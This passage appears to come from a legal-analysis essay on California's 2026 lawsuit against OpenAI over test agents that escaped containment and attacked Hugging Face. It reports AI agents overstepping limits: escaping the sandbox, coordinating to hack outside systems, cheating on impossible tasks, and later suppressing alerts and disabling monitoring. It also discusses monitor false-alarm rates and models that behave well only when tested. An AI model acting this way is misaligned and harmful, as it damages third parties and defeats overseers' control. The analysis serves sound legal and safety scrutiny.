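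OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta repeated on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). California defendants have 30 days to answer a complaint after receiving it, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

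### Containing the agents

The state would need an expert in computer security more than one in AI safety to show that the test environment was too weak. OpenAI's best defence is that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which it could not have repaired in advance. The state's expert could reply that one unknown flaw should not be enough to let an agent escape, because careful organisations put several independent barriers between a dangerous program and the internet. OpenAI endorsed this principle in its own report, writing that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

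The defence is also weaker because OpenAI was testing how well its models could find unknown flaws, so it had reason to expect that they would find some. By 5 July it knew that agents had taken over a supporting service. It blocked the routes they had used and resumed testing two days later, but the agents then got out through a different flaw in the same software. An expert could compare these tests with security research on live computer viruses, which is usually done on machines cut off from other networks.

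Bonta's complaint that OpenAI removed safeguards is weaker by itself. A developer can't learn what a model can do if filters block it. Specialists broadly agree that a capability test should bring out the model's best performance, so OpenAI's expert would have good support on that point. But a developer that removes one kind of protection has more reason to strengthen the others.

The state would need some evidence from AI science to show that OpenAI should have expected the agents to attack outsiders. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

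OpenAI worked out these figures after the attack, so they don't show what it knew before. One of the outside investigators also wrote a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If a specialist in these risks was surprised, a careful developer might have been too.

However, tort law generally asks whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, and a judge might apply similar reasoning to a nuisance claim. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that it has studied extensively. An expert could testify that models given a hard task sometimes look for forbidden ways to complete it, and other experts would be unlikely to disagree. Perhaps few experts would have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate, but the state may not need to prove that anyone should have predicted it.

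### Monitoring and the early warnings

The state's strongest evidence on monitoring concerns the alerts that OpenAI's security tools raised on 27 June and 5 July. Staff traced the first alert to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network, but they let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board by early July.

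*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) is the security research firm IANS's reading of these events. If it is right, the state could call someone who has run a security team to explain when on-call staff should stop a suspicious program. The witness would not have to say whether anyone can reliably detect a deceptive model. OpenAI could call another experienced manager to defend the decision based on what staff knew at the time, and the judge would have to choose between them, as in an ordinary data breach dispute.

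A harder question is whether OpenAI should have had other AI systems review the agents' actions. The company later ran the reviewer from one of its public products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The state could quote this finding, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. A reviewer that only monitors needn't interfere with a capability test, unlike a filter that blocks the model.

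But OpenAI reported testing the reviewer on runs involved in the incident, and that test doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million tests and agents try to escape in 100 of them. A reviewer that catches 90 of those attempts but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other tests would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. An expert would need to know the reviewer's false-alarm rate before calling it an obvious precaution.

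OpenAI also found that giving models the instructions and software it uses for customers could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems. According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had been 100 times less likely to join in, about seven would still have done so on average. If they had acted independently, the chance that at least one would attack would have been 99.9 percent. The instructions and software might have made the attack much smaller, but preventing it would still have required better containment.

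OpenAI could add that its rivals did no better. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on written instructions to restrain them. This is evidence of industry custom, but a court could conclude that the whole industry was too lax.

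### How quickly OpenAI noticed

The parties disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the August report, OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face, and the two companies then compared evidence. A court should be able to settle this from logs and emails, without an expert. Either way, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the break-in by itself days earlier, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

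A computer-security expert would need to assess whether OpenAI was too slow, and the answer depends on when the expert starts counting. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert came 11 days later, on 19 July. The security firm Mandiant found that the median time before an organisation discovered an intruder was also 11 days in the attacks it investigated in 2024. OpenAI's expert could therefore call the company's speed typical.

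The comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because most victims don't know that an intruder exists, whereas OpenAI had started the agents itself, chosen their task and kept records of what they did. If the expert counts instead from late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet, OpenAI had about six weeks to act before the agents began targeting Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The state's expert would still have to explain why staff should have understood those signals at the time.

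### What OpenAI told the public

The claim about misleading statements needs the least expertise. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control and with constant oversight. The state would compare OpenAI's exact words with its internal records. If the company said oversight was constant but left some tests unwatched, its statement was false, even if little is known about how to supervise AI.

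Vaguer assurances are harder to disprove. Courts often treat general praise such as "robust" as opinion, and OpenAI could argue that some of its statements concerned only its public products. An expert might help by explaining what a "secure" environment means to a technical reader.

The state also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If OpenAI disputes the state's description of them, experts may have to say what counts as losing control, a term with no settled definition. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a company's computer systems have both escaped their limits, but the second is far more dangerous.

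This claim could also produce the largest penalty. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. But in some cases about misleading sales, California courts have counted a violation for each person who received the statement. A million recipients would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant, although judges can set far lower amounts. The evidence for such a penalty might include almost no AI safety science.

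### What the court could order

California courts generally don't issue an injunction over past conduct unless it is likely to recur. OpenAI could argue that it has already tightened network isolation, added monitoring and built tools for stopping tests quickly. The state would need experts to show that those changes are not enough, which would be hard because AI safety is an immature field.

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems they were not meant to use. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators in such cases should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Even then, experts have no agreed way to prove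 that retraining has removed a tendency to misbehave, partly because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

Evidence from after July could help the state. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI report that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings can't prove what OpenAI knew in July, but they suggest that the danger remains.

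The judge could avoid much of the scientific dispute by ordering measures that work even if the models misbehave. The order might prohibit dangerous cyber tests on any system that can reach the internet, and require staff to halt a test when agents leave their permitted area. A security expert could check whether OpenAI complied. An order to make its models "adequately aligned" would probably be as unenforceable as the order against LabMD.

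### Two opposite arguments from immature science

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they argue that the developers know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", and ask a court to stop the developers. California says OpenAI left out necessary safeguards, while the nonprofits say adequate ones don't exist.

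Developers can use the same scientific uncertainty in their defence, arguing that they broke no standard because nobody knows which safeguards are adequate. OpenAI has not made this argument publicly, but Pusateri's remark that every major lab faces the same challenge suggests it. IANS reported that its security specialists thought OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

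This defence is good where the science is unsettled. An expert would struggle to show that OpenAI trained its research model worse than a careful developer would have, because specialists don't know how to make a persistent model reliably respect its limits. But they do know how to isolate a computer and respond to an alarm. A developer that can't predict what its model will do has more reason to do both well, because it has to rely on the barriers around the model.

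The nonprofits start from the claim that nobody can yet guarantee how an AI system will behave, which agrees with the findings of Bengio and colleagues. That claim alone doesn't show that existing safeguards are useless or that developers should stop. Several imperfect barriers may together reduce a risk a great deal, and a court would have to compare the remaining risk with everything society would lose if developers stopped.

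Suppose another year of frontier development would bring $500 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. Stopping development for that year is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. Nobody has a way to measure that reduction, so one expert could estimate 0.1 percentage points and support continuing, while another could estimate 10 and support stopping.

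The nonprofits quote the developers' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". A court may well admit such statements against the speaker's own company, but a statement with no calculation behind it is weak evidence of a probability. One of the Sam Altman quotations dates from February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, a requirement that this law places on private plaintiffs but not on the Attorney General.

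The same argument is much stronger when applied to a single dangerous activity. Suppose that pausing the cyber tests for a month from 5 July would have cost OpenAI $20 million, and that an attack on another company would have done $200 million of damage. If the pause would have prevented the attack, it would have been worthwhile if the probability of an attack was above 10 percent. Agents had just taken over one of OpenAI's own services, so an expert could defend an estimate above 10 percent without forecasting the future of AI.

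OpenAI could cite the nonprofits' claim that no adequate safeguards exist to argue that it could not have left out necessary ones, as California alleges. The developers could cite California's claim that better safeguards would have prevented the attack to argue, against the nonprofits, that development can continue with those safeguards. An expert who testified for both sets of plaintiffs would have to reconcile the two claims. The best explanation is probably that specialists know much more about keeping a model inside a sealed test than about making it operate safely once it has access to the outside world.
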